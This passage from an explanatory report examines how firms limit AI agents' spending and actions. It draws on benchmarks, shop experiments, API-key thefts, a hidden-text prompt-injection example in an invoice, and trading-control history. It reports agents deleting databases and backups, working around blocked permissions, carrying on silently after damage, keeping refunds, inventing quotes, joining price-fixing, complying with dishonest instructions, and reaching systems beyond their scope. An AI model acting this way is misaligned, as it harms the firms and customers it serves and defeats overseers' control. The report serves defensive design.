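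Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, measured this trade-off on 1,936 actions from their own test set. They compared a basic check of roles and permitted tools with a fuller check that also covered data, budgets, approvals and the chain of agents involved. An action counted as "stopped" if the software refused it, restricted it or sent it to a person.

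| | Basic check | Fuller check |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions stopped | 67.1% | 94.8% |
| Safe actions wrongly stopped | 2.1% | 4.2% |
| Tasks completed | 90.7% | 86.9% |

More than 40% of the actions in the test were unsafe, whereas the manufacturer's agent gets only about one payment in 500 wrong, or four of its 2,000 a month. If the fuller check performed on those payments as it did in the test, it would catch about one more wrong payment a month and hold up another 42 sound ones. At six minutes each and $50 an hour, the extra reviews would cost a little over $200 and save about $1,100. If the agent got only one payment in 5,000 wrong, they would cost about twice as much as they saved.

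Tripathi and colleagues trace many of the remaining misses to incorrect labels, such as a confidential document marked as ordinary. More rules wouldn't fix this, because they would all use the same incorrect labels.

### How much of the harm is financial

Public reports suggest that agents don't do most of their damage by spending money, so spending limits alone are probably not enough. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) collects reports of AI systems that caused harm without any attacker. Halamish and Tokarev, who work for the security software company Cyera, count 137 cases of real-world damage, but the breakdown in their text doesn't match the one in their chart.

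| Type of damage | Text | Chart |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted data or code | 65 | 69 |
| Disrupted services | 30 | 30 |
| Hidden corruption | 23 | 29 |
| Financial harm | 19 | 10 |
| Total | 137 | 138 |

Financial harm makes up 14% of the cases according to the text and 7% according to the chart. The total is also unclear. Halamish and Tokarev report 188 cases, but their three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137, which add up to 218. Some cases may belong to more than one category, though Halamish and Tokarev don't say so. By any of these figures, most of the damage cases were not mainly financial.

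Financial harm accounts for a tenth of the cases, but not necessarily a tenth of the money lost, since an outage can cost a firm a great deal without a single payment. Newspapers are also more likely to hear about a deleted database than an overpaid invoice, and Halamish and Tokarev acknowledge that their collection favours dramatic incidents. Coding agents caused most of the deletions, and an invoice agent that can't reach the firm's servers could hardly repeat them.

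In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) catalogued 487 public reports, 92 of them failures with no attacker. Like Khan's catalogue of overspending, this collection can't give a failure rate, and they decline to estimate one.

### Deleted data and how to get it back

*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes three deletions. In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, and the platform restored it. In February 2026, an agent deleted the database of DataTalks.Club along with its automatic backups. Amazon, which hosted the data, recovered it a day later from an internal copy. In April, an agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, deleted the company's database and the backups stored beside it, but the hosting provider had its own backups.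 In all three cases, the data survived because somebody had a copy that the agent couldn't reach.

Kaya and colleagues then tested which precautions limit the damage. They used a script rather than a model to make a fixed list of mistakes on four common databases. Restoring a minimal backup, set up as each database's documentation recommends, undid every loss of protected data. But nobody had done any work between the backup and the mistake, so the test doesn't show how much recent work a firm would lose by restoring a backup.

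In tests, narrow write access, which lets an account add, change and delete individual rows but not remove whole tables, prevented every table removal. It prevented only a quarter of the mass deletions and none of the mass updates, because permission to change one row usually covers all of them.

In a separate experiment, Kaya and colleagues gave small open models (8 to 12 billion parameters) tasks such as freeing up disk space. When the narrow account stopped a model from emptying or removing a table, the model deleted rows from it instead in 6 of 36 trials on one database and 8 of 36 on another. Because the models were small, these rates are weak evidence of how often current commercial agents would do this, but the permissions would allow any agent to do it.

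Firms can't rely on the agent to report damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 incidents and exploits involving files. In 68% of the reports that describe the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had happened. Of the reports that record whether the files could be recovered, 40% involved permanent loss of some or all of them. Overwriting was slightly more common than deletion, so firms need earlier versions of existing files as well as a recycle bin.

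The manufacturer could limit mass changes by capping the number of records the agent changes, as it caps the agent's spending. Its software might let the agent change 20 supplier records in one action and 100 in a day, and send anything larger to a person. Kaya and colleagues didn't test such a limit, but it would restrict the mass deletions and updates that narrow write access still allows.

| Loss that a money limit leaves open | Rule that could bound it | What could still go wrong |
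|---|---|---|
| Deleted records | Deletions become final after 30 days, and the agent can't reach the backups | Nobody notices within 30 days |
| Wrong changes to many records | Limits on records changed per action and per day, with old versions kept | Small errors build up over months |
| Confidential prices sent to a competitor | No free-form emails to other suppliers after the agent reads a price list | Somebody has labelled the list as ordinary |
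| Promises the firm didn't authorise | Fixed replies only, and a person for the rest | The person approves without reading |
| Disrupted services | No access to servers or system settings, and a limit on requests per minute | Permitted changes still break another system |

The firm can set fairly loose rules for changes to its own records if it has tested that it can restore them. The strictest rules should cover what the agent sends outside the firm, because the firm can't take that back.

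## How agents choose inside their limits

A purchase can be within every limit and still be a poor choice, such as bearings for a packing line that is about to close. How often an agent chooses badly depends partly on the model, but experiments suggest the number of options the limits allow also matters.

### A slot machine and $100

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six language models play a simulated slot machine. Each game started with $100. A bet won 30% of the time and paid three times the stake, so every dollar bet lost 10 cents on average. The models could stop at any time, and the best choice was not to bet at all.

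Each model played 1,600 games in which every bet was $10 and another 1,600 in which it chose a new amount between $5 and $100 each round.

| Model | Released | Bankrupt, $10 bets | Bankrupt, chosen bets | Average loss, $10 bets | Average loss, chosen bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 2024 | 0% | 5.4% | $4.25 | $16.99 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2025 | 0% | 6.3% | $1.60 | $7.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2024 | 0% | 20.5% | $4.90 | $51.77 |
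| GPT-4o mini | 2024 | 0% | 21.3% | $1.69 | $11.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 3.1% | 48.1% | $5.34 | $27.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 0.4% | 72.3% | $9.96 | $59.63 |

No model could lose more than its $100 under either rule, but all six lost much more of it when they chose their own bets. The machine keeps a tenth of the money bet, so a model's average loss depends mainly on how much it bets in total. Llama bet a total of $90 per game with fixed bets and $570 when it chose its own, which was more than its $100 because it could bet its winnings again.

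### Larger bets or more decisions

In this comparison, a model that chooses its bets makes more decisions and can also bet ten times as much in a round. To separate these effects, Lee and colleagues gave three of the models the same maximum under both rules, testing maximums of $10, $30, $50 and $70. At $70, for example, the model either had to bet $70 each time or could bet anything up to $70.

Models went bankrupt more often when they could choose their bets, even though their average bets were smaller. This was true at every maximum bet, and the average difference ranged from 7 to 45 percentage points. One reason is that some models declined to play when the bet was fixed at $70. GPT-4o mini declined 64% of those games but played every time when it could choose the amount. This can't explain the results for Gemini, which played every game under both rules and went bankrupt in 20% of games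 with fixed $70 bets and 62% with chosen bets.

The wording of the prompt also affected whether models went bankrupt. The games with equal maximums used a prompt with five extra sentences, including an instruction for the model to set its own target and a hint of a hidden pattern. Without those sentences, two of the three models never went bankrupt under either rule.

A further experiment gave Llama one more freedom at a time.

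| Betting rule | Average bet | Average rounds | Bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| $70 every round | $67.80 | 1.0 | 2% |
| Model picks one amount up to $70 and keeps it | $36.60 | 1.9 | 5% |
| Model picks a new amount each round, up to $70 | $30.90 | 15.9 | 85% |
| Model picks a new amount each round, up to $100 | $31.10 | 15.1 | 80% |

Raising the maximum from $70 to $100 made no clear difference, but letting the model pick a new amount after each result made a big one. Lee and colleagues conclude that the harm comes from the choice a model makes after a loss, when it may try to win the money back.

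Another possible explanation that fits the table is that the freedom to change the bet merely kept Llama playing a losing game for longer. Under the first two rules, it usually stopped after a round or two, which is hardly long enough to go bankrupt. Both explanations suggest that a firm should restrict what an agent can do after something has gone wrong.

The size of the limit still matters. In a second game, the models chose between three losing investments and a safe exit. When the amount was fixed, bankruptcy rose from 5.8% with a $10 stake to 46.5% with a $70 stake, and the stake had more effect than any other factor Lee and colleagues varied. Letting the models choose a smaller amount mostly made these games longer.

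### Targets and warnings

In the investment game, telling the models to set their own target nearly doubled the bankruptcy rate, from about 19% to 36%. In roughly half of these games the model raised its target during play, so the target was not a reliable stopping point. (Counting only targets that the model stated outright, this happened in 25 to 37% of games.) An instruction to make as much money as possible had no such effect. Letting a purchasing agent set or revise its own savings target therefore seems unwise, even if somebody else sets its budget.

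Warnings reduced bankruptcies but did not reliably prevent them. Lee and colleagues told five models that the slot machine lost money on average and that stopping at once was best. When the models could choose bets of up to $70, the warning cut the bankruptcy rate from 32% to 2% for Gemini and from 15% to zero for Gemma, but Llama's rate was still 47%, down from 82%. The two GPT models had not gone bankrupt in this experiment even without the warning.

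All six models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and nobody appears to have repeated the comparison of fixed and chosen bets with a current model. *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses a slot machine, but it tests only GPT-4.1. In *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026), OpenAI's models chose between a certain loss and a gamble that might avoid it. GPT-4.1 gambled more often than GPT-4o, which gambled more often than GPT-4. These models are also old, but the result is a reason not to assume each new model will be more cautious than the last.

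### Tools with prices

A business has to spend money on things worth having, unlike a gambler at a slot machine, who is never offered a good bet. An agent can therefore fail by spending too little as well as too much. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026), written by four employees of the business software company Atlassian, tested for both mistakes.

Their 304 tasks are mostly questions that an agent answers by looking through documents. Each tool has a price, and each task states a budget. A keyword search of local files costs 18 units, reading a document 22, a web search 70, a deep-research tool 260 and a call to a person 520. A cheap search is enough to find the answer in 72 tasks, and only the deep-research tool can reach it in another 115. The rest test whether the agent picks the right model, or gives up when a question has no answer.

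Wu and colleagues define the value of an attempt as

- R − λC if the answer is right and C ≤ B
- −λC if the answer is wrong and C ≤ B
- −∞ if C > B

where C is what the agent spent, B is the budget, R is the value of a right answer and λ is the weight on cost. It follows that a tool with price c is worth using if the budget still covers it and it raises the chance of a right answer by more than λc/R. If R is 1,000 and λ is 1, the deep-research tool has to add at least 26 percentage points.

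The last line of the formula means that no answer, however good, makes up for going over budget by even one unit. But the software didn't block the extra spending. It let the agent continue and then marked the task as failed. The benchmark therefore measures whether agents keep to a budget they know about, while the token-cap experiment described earlier tested how well they work under a hard cap.

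The prices are in abstract units because real prices change and differ between providers. Wu and colleagues multiplied or divided each price by a random factor of up to 2 to check that their choice of numbers didn't matter much. The ranking of the intended and wasteful ways of doing a task never changed, and with factors of up to 3 it almost never did. The results can therefore support claims about which tool an agent should have preferred, but a firm can't convert them into dollars.

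### Too much spending and too little

Wu and colleagues counted a task as a success only if the agent consulted evidence, gave the right answer and stayed within the budget. Among the agents that called tools directly, Claude Sonnet succeeded in 24.0% of tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 17.4% and GPT-5.4 in 3.9%.

On the tasks that needed only a cheap search, Sonnet exceeded the budget 74% of the time and Gemini 99%. When Wu and colleagues raised the budget for these tasks, all three models spent more, although the tasks were no harder.

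| Average units spent | Budget of 90 | Budget of 240 | Budget of 480 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34 | 62 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet | 122 | 161 | 191 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 116 | 191 | 248 |

At the largest budget, Gemini used the deep-research tool in 19.4% of these tasks, up from 1.4%. If an organisation sets a generous budget as a precaution, its agent may spend more without doing better work.

GPT-5.4 had the opposite problem. On the 115 tasks that needed deep research, an adequate search cost about 322 units. With a budget of 202, the agent couldn't afford one and never tried. It used the research tool in only one task with a budget of 370, and in three tasks (less than 3%) with a budget of 644. In most runs it called no tool. It spent the least of the three models on average, so a finance department that looked only at spending would probably rate it the best. But it spent by far the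 most per success, about 2,500 units compared with about 860 for Sonnet.

Coding agents did better. Claude Code, with the newer Opus 4.8 model, succeeded in 65.1% of tasks. But Wu and colleagues estimated these agents' costs afterwards from running time and the number of files changed, so the higher score doesn't show that the agents chose tools economically. Each agent attempted each task only once, and a Claude model marked the answers. A human reviewer checked 96 of them and agreed with the model on 91.7%. In every disagreement, the model's marking was too generous.

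### A shop in an office

Experiments with real shops are less controlled, but they involve actual customers and stock. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic put an agent called Claudius in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, stocked the shelves and placed the orders.

In the first phase, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money. It needed a person to pay for each purchase, but it could set prices freely. Anthropic reports that most of its expensive mistakes involved those prices. Customers talked it into discounts, and it gave some products away. The shop's value fell most sharply when Claudius bought many metal cubes and sold them at a loss. It also passed up profitable offers, such as $100 from a customer for a pack of soft drinks that sold online for $15. After one discussion it announced an end to discount codes, but it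 was offering them again within days.

For the second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The stock records now always showed what each item had cost, and Claudius could collect payment before placing an order. Anthropic also instructed Claudius to research the price and delivery time of a new product before replying to a customer who asked for it.

Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, named Seymour Cash, whose approval was needed for financial decisions. It told Claudius not to price anything below a 50% margin. The number of discounts fell by about 80%, and giveaways halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these lost the shop the revenue from the whole sale rather than part of it. Seymour Cash refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Both agents used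 the same underlying model and, as Anthropic notes, had many of the same weaknesses.

Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared in the second phase. Anthropic mostly credits the better tools and the compulsory research, and suspects that the chief executive may have been a hindrance. This explanation seems plausible, but nobody can be sure, because the model, the tools and the instructions all changed in the same period, and customers had also grown tired of asking for discounts.

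The Wall Street Journal's newsroom also tried the system. According to Futurism, the agent started with $1,000 and went broke after placing orders that included a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. A list of permitted products would have blocked these orders, but a smaller balance could still have covered the cheaper ones.

### A shop with $100,000

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a San Francisco shop managed by an agent called Luna, which also runs on Claude. Luna chooses the stock, sets the prices and plans the staff's shifts. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Luna received a $100,000 budget and a company credit card. Separate software compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the lab when Luna breaks a rule.

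After about five months, a little over $60,000 of the budget was left, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). The shop had taken in about $20,000, and running the model had cost about the same. Luna priced one book at $48, though it normally sells for $25. No spending limit would catch this mistake, because overpricing drives away customers rather than taking money out of the shop's account. A price check like the one described earlier for purchases could catch it if the firm also applied it to sales.

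Luna also failed to enforce the attendance policy it had written. It lost track of the policy and for months did nothing about an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. When the lab told it to search its memory for the policy, Luna recommended dismissing the employee.

Luna's budget did not cover some of the largest commitments. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, or $270,000 in total, nearly three times what Luna could spend. Fortune (2026) reports that the lab is also the legal employer of the workers Luna picked and guarantees their pay. An agent that chooses staff can therefore commit its owner to wages without making a payment, much as an agent that writes to suppliers can commit its owner to a price.

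A café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm seems to have had a better start. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) covers its first two weeks, too short a time to judge whether it is profitable.

### A simulated year

Because a single real shop can't show how well different models would have done in the same position, Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent manages a vending machine business. The first version appeared in 2025. *Vending-Bench 2* covers a simulated year and ranks models by their average final balance over five runs. According to Epoch AI, this version added dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds.

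Scores have risen quickly. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reported $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6, which was then ahead of its main rivals. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times the top score, though this figure doesn't come from people playing the game.

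The final balance doesn't show how an agent made its money. Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund for an expired chocolate bar and then kept the money. Andon Labs also runs a version in which several agents compete. In six runs of that version, Opus 5 paid a total of $8.54 in refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Opus 5 also invented quotes from competing suppliers and joined price-fixing schemes, though it had noted that these might be illegal. GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in refunds and still won, so an agent could evidently succeed without withholding them.

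An agent that behaves better may still score lower. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that this model took part in fewer price cartels than its predecessors and deceived nobody as far as the lab could find, but performed worse. A real firm would probably lose some of the extra profit from unpaid refunds to disputed payments, lost customers or fines. Software could take this choice away from the agent by paying every refund that meets the firm's published conditions.

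### A narrower range or a lower total

The slot-machine results allow a rough comparison between limiting an agent's choices and limiting its money. With the same $100 at risk, fixing the bet at $10 cut the average loss by 75% to 91%, depending on the model. Achieving the same reduction with a smaller starting sum would have required giving the models about $9 to $25, assuming they still lost the same share of their money.

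Cutting a gambling budget by 80% does no harm, but the same cut in a business would also block useful purchases. Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing agent may spend $20,000 a month on spare parts, and it spends $16,000 well and wastes $4,000. Of the waste, $3,000 goes on trying second and third parts when the first fails to repair a machine. The $16,000 spent well includes $500 of such follow-up orders.

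If the firm lowers the limit to $16,000, and good and bad orders are evenly mixed, the limit blocks $800 of waste and $3,200 of useful parts. If the firm instead sends every repeat order for the same fault to a mechanic, and the mechanic judges each one correctly, it avoids $3,000 of waste and only delays $500 of useful parts.

The rule does better here because most of the waste follows an event that software can detect. If the same $4,000 were spread across ordinary first orders, no simple rule would catch it. A narrow range also blocks good choices that nobody foresaw. A shop restricted to snacks and drinks would have avoided the loss on metal cubes but missed out on custom stress balls, which became the most popular custom product in Project Vend's second phase.

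A rule has to cover every way of making the same mistake. When Claudius gave fewer discounts, the shop gave more refunds and credits instead. A better rule would count discounts, refunds and credits together and require the customer's final payment to be more than the item cost, with exceptions for faulty goods.

Even with a narrow range, the firm still needs a limit on total spending in case one fault repeats across many orders. That limit should count everything the agent spends, not just the fall in its balance. Otherwise, an agent that may spend what it earns, as a shopkeeper does, can keep spending long after it has used up the original amount. Llama put $570 through the slot machine this way.

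Neither kind of limit would have helped GPT-5.4, which needed to spend more. A firm with an agent like that could have software call the expensive tool automatically when a cheap search finds nothing. To find out which problem its agent has, the manufacturer could run the same fifty past orders through it under two different budgets. If the agent spends more under the larger budget but chooses no better, the smaller one is enough. If it leaves necessary work undone under both, the budget isn't the cause.

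## Theft, manipulation and agents that leave their task

The agents described so far mostly lost money by choosing badly. A firm can also lose money when someone sets out to take it. An outsider may steal the key an agent uses or plant instructions in something the agent reads. An employee may tell the agent to do something dishonest. An agent may also go beyond its task without being asked.

The cause matters because a thief with a stolen key doesn't go through the agent. The manufacturer applies its rules on suppliers and purchase orders in its own payment software, so those rules don't affect requests that the thief sends straight to the model's provider. The firm's protection against theft depends on limits that the provider applies to the key or the account.

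### An $18,000 bill on a $7 budget

Jesse Davies, an AI consultant in Australia, had set a budget of A$10 (about $7) on his Google Cloud account. Overnight, somebody sent more than 60,000 requests to Google's Gemini models, charged to his account, and he woke up to a bill of A$25,672.86 (about $18,400), according to Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget*.

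According to Davies, the attacker never obtained his API key. Davies had published a small web service from Google's AI Studio months earlier, and its address was still public. The service held the key, and Google's software used it to sign every incoming request, so anyone who found the address could spend his money. Davies had two-factor authentication and a separate key for each project, but neither protects a service that accepts requests from everyone.

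He received a budget alert the next morning, after Google had charged A$10,000 to his card. Another A$15,000 in charges followed while he was talking to Google's support staff. Google has apparently since waived the bill.

The budget only sent alerts, so it didn't stop the spending. Google Cloud's *Create, edit, or delete budgets and budget alerts* explains that a budget tracks costs and sends emails when spending passes certain percentages of the chosen amount. Customers can connect the alerts to software that cuts off spending, but they have to set this up separately.

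Davies' account also had a real cap, which came with its billing tier. Google's *Billing* lists the caps on monthly Gemini spending and the conditions for moving up:

| Tier | Condition | Monthly cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An active billing account | $250 |
| 2 | $100 paid, and 3 days since the first payment | $2,000 |
| 3 | $1,000 paid, and 30 days since the first payment | $20,000 to $100,000 or more |

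Davies started in Tier 2. (The $1,400 cap in the article's headline is probably the same $2,000, misread as Australian dollars.) When the account passed $1,000 during the attack, Google automatically moved it to Tier 3, where the lowest cap was higher than the amount the attacker went on to spend.

The conditions for Tier 3 make this likely to happen again. An account more than 30 days old qualifies once it has paid $1,000, which is half of its Tier 2 cap. If Google charges the card as spending grows, payments for the thief's use count towards Tier 3, and the cap rises before spending reaches it. The Tier 2 cap therefore gives an established customer little protection against a sudden theft.

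### How common this is, and where the keys come from

Other customers have reported similar bills. In *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar* (Johnson, 2026), the head of a small recruitment software company says his Google bill had never passed $50 a month before he was charged $10,138 within minutes, mostly for AI video and images. Another customer believed that a cap would stop any bill above $250. *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, written by someone whose family runs a tyre shop in Brazil, attributes a bill of about $14,000 partly to billing thresholds that rose automatically during the attack. These are the victims' own accounts and don't show how often caps fail.

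Some of the victims had followed Google's earlier advice that customers could safely put the key for a Google map in a website's public code. But when somebody enabled Gemini on the same project, the old key began to work for Gemini too, according to The Hacker News' *Thousands of Public Google Cloud API Keys Exposed with Gemini Access* (2026). The security firm Truffle Security found 2,863 such keys on the public internet. Google told Johnson that most incidents happen because customers leak their credentials, for example in public code.

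A policy rule can help here if the provider enforces it. Nobody can generate videos with a key that works only for maps, whatever the account's spending limit. But new Google Cloud keys were unrestricted by default when Truffle Security checked.

### What Google has changed

Google now lets customers set their own spending caps. In March, it announced a monthly cap for each project and introduced the automatic tier upgrades (Stephen and Babar, *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, 2026). In July, it announced a trial of caps on ordinary cloud budgets, along with earlier warnings of unusual spending (Nambi, *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*, 2026). Those caps became generally available in November, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026).

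| Control | What happens at the limit | How spending can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Budget with alerts only | Google sends an email | Nothing stops it |
| Tier cap | Gemini stops for the whole billing account | The cap rises automatically |
| Project cap in AI Studio | Gemini stops for that project | A delay of about ten minutes, and long tasks already under way |
| Spend cap on a cloud budget | One service stops in one project | A short delay, requests in progress, and other projects or services |
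| Prepaid credit | All Gemini keys on the account stop | A short delay, and automatic refills |

The customer pays for whatever is spent during the ten-minute delay before a cap takes effect. The Hacker News describes a thief who reportedly ran up $82,314 in two days on an account that normally spent $180 a month. That averages about $290 every ten minutes, so a $200 project cap would have held the loss to roughly $500. *Unexpected €54k billing spike in 13 hours*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes a theft that averaged about €700 every ten minutes. A cap with a ten-minute delay therefore limits losses fairly well, though a thief who spends in bursts could exceed it by more.

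The new caps protect only customers who set them. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* tells customers to choose enforcement instead of "alerts only" when they create a budget. It also says that if somebody lifts a cap, the cap won't trigger again until the next month unless they also raise the amount. A manager who lifts a $200 cap on the 3rd to finish an urgent job may leave the service with no project cap for four weeks.

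Google is also moving to block unrestricted keys from using Gemini, according to a reply in the forum thread that appears to come from its staff. It reimbursed both customers Johnson named, but he reports that it has kept the automatic tier upgrades.

### Instructions hidden in an invoice

In a prompt injection, the attacker uses the agent's own access. Suppose a dishonest supplier sends the manufacturer an invoice with a false claim, in white text on a white background, that the finance manager has approved an extra $9,900 for storage. A clerk would not see the claim, but the agent reads it with the rest of the page. If the agent treats it as an instruction, it submits a request through the payment tool to pay $9,900 into an account already on file.

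The payment is below the $10,000 limit and satisfies the recipient rule. But no purchase order covers storage, so the amount rule sends the payment to a person. Exact rules that rely on the firm's own records are therefore a good defence against hidden text.

The refund agent has no purchase order to check, but its $1,000 limit caps the loss from each payment. The average honest mistake cost $208 under this limit, whereas an attacker who knows or guesses the limit will ask for $999 every time. Raising the limit to $2,000 added only $10 to the cost of the average mistake, but it would double the cost of each successful attack. A firm that sets its limits from a record of past mistakes will probably set them too high to contain fraud.

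The $20,000 daily limit would stop the attacker after about twenty refunds. An exact rule could do better by allowing refunds only to the card that paid for the order, and only up to the price paid. The attacker would then have to buy something first, and could at most get the money back and keep the goods.

A model that usually ignores planted instructions makes attacks succeed less often, but it doesn't limit the loss when one does. An attacker can send 200 emails for almost nothing, and if each has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

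If the hidden text is written to obtain another supplier's price list instead of money, no spending cap applies, but the rule that allows only fixed replies would stop the agent from sending it.

### Employees who let the agent do the cheating

An employee who wants to cheat can instruct the agent directly, without hidden text, because giving it instructions is part of the job. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them.

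In the first experiment, 597 people watched ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for every point reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents, while claiming ten sixes earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others used one of three methods to instruct a simple program to report for them.

| How participants reported | Honest participants |
|---|---|
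| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data for the program to learn from | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave almost the same rates. Köbis and colleagues think people cheat more when they don't have to spell out the lie. Someone who writes "if the die shows 2, report 6" knows exactly what the program will do, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to it.

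The 15% probably exaggerates the effect. The dial had seven settings, and only the one at the accuracy end counted as honest, so people choosing at random would have counted as honest about 14% of the time. But the main results held when Köbis and colleagues compared the reported rolls instead, and when they changed the labels on the dial.

They then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language, for a human agent and for a language model. The participants described about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating, and they asked for it no more often from the models than from the human agents. When the instructions asked for as much cheating as possible, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79%. About half of the human agents refused, although they earned more if they complied.

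Another experiment used a task closer to office work, in which people declared their earnings and paid a 35% tax to the Red Cross. The models complied with about 60% of the fully dishonest requests, a lower rate than in the other task. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of such requests. A firm that replaces a clerk with an AI agent may therefore lose the chance that the clerk would refuse a dishonest request, a safeguard that its written controls don't mention.

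All four models are old, so the experiment can't show how often current ones would comply. Only a few cents were at stake, and a clerk who might lose their job by refusing could behave differently from a stranger online.

The best remedy Köbis and colleagues found was a sentence at the end of the user's instructions that flatly prohibited misreporting in that particular task. General reminders about honesty worked less well on the newer models. Because the prohibition is only part of the instructions, an employee who writes them may be able to delete it.

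A spending cap limits what an employee can steal through an agent if the agent's payments count towards the employee's own spending limit. Otherwise, a buyer who may spend $5,000 a month could spend another $5,000 through the agent. A cap does not prevent false reports. Suppose a sales manager tells an agent to "get this quarter over target", and the agent records January's deliveries as December's sales. A rule that takes the date of each sale from the haulier's delivery record would prevent this, however vague the instruction.

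Spending caps and policy rules cannot verify a claim when there is no independent record to check it against. For example, they cannot establish whether a $180 dinner was with a client, as an employee told the agent. A cap on meals still limits the loss, and a log of the instructions gives an auditor something to check later.

### Limits that the agent can change

An agent may also exceed its authority without any instruction to do so, either open or hidden in text. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that agents under test had reached systems outside their assigned scope, and METR reported the same of OpenAI's agents in August. A firm should therefore rely on a limit only if the agent can't change it.

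A firm using Google's spending caps can easily let an agent change its own limit. Anyone with the editor role on a project can set its cap in AI Studio, so if the manufacturer gives a coding agent that role to update a web service, the agent can also raise its own cap. Removing that permission may not be enough, because each of the newer caps covers a single project, and an agent that can create projects could spend money in one without a cap. Moving a project to another billing account also deletes its budget caps and lifts any that have already stopped a service.

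The same applies to policy rules. An invoice agent that can edit the supplier file can satisfy the recipient rule by adding a bank account there. An agent may also get around a limit without changing it, as the Codex session did when it found a second key in its working folder.

The manufacturer can check all this on a test system. A member of staff would log in as the agent and try to raise the cap, create a project, add a supplier's bank account and read the other stored keys. Every attempt should fail. The check should also include spending up to the limit, because the cap on Davies' account rose without anyone editing it, as a result of the spending it was supposed to stop.

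## What limits on automated trading have and have not stopped

Stockbrokers were letting software commit millions of dollars in seconds long before AI agents could pay invoices. Official investigations into some of their worst failures describe each limit the firm had and what that limit did on the day. The public mostly learns of AI agents' failures from news reports and victims' accounts, which rarely go into such detail.

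### What US brokers must check

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in November 2010. The rule covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange, including those that let customers trade through them (SEC, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, 2010).

The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires a broker to decide in advance how much credit each customer may use and how much of its own capital it will put at risk. Its controls must reject any order that would push the total over either limit. They must also reject orders that look like mistakes because the price or size is out of range or the order seems to repeat an earlier one. The size check can apply to each order or to all the orders in a short period.

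The broker must keep these financial checks under its own "direct and exclusive control", so a customer with fast trading software can't run them itself. At least once a year, the broker must review its controls and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

The rule requires "appropriate" thresholds but sets no dollar amounts, so a broker can have every required check and still set one too loosely to be useful. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures* describes a firm whose volume check allowed a single order for five times a stock's normal daily volume. The firm later cut the limit to 30% of normal daily volume.

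### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out how it lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012. (Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.)

Knight's routing software filled a customer's order by sending a series of smaller orders to the exchanges. An old part of this software, called Power Peg, had a counter that stopped it once the customer's order was full. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg would still stop when an order was full.

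In late July 2012, Knight set out to install new code to replace Power Peg on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one server and nobody checked the work. The new code responded to the same setting that had once switched on Power Peg. When orders with that setting arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the exchanges after the customers' orders had been filled.

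Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own and would have to buy back.

| Control at Knight | What it did on 1 August |
|---|---|
| Checks on customers' orders | Came before the router, so they missed the orders that the router created |
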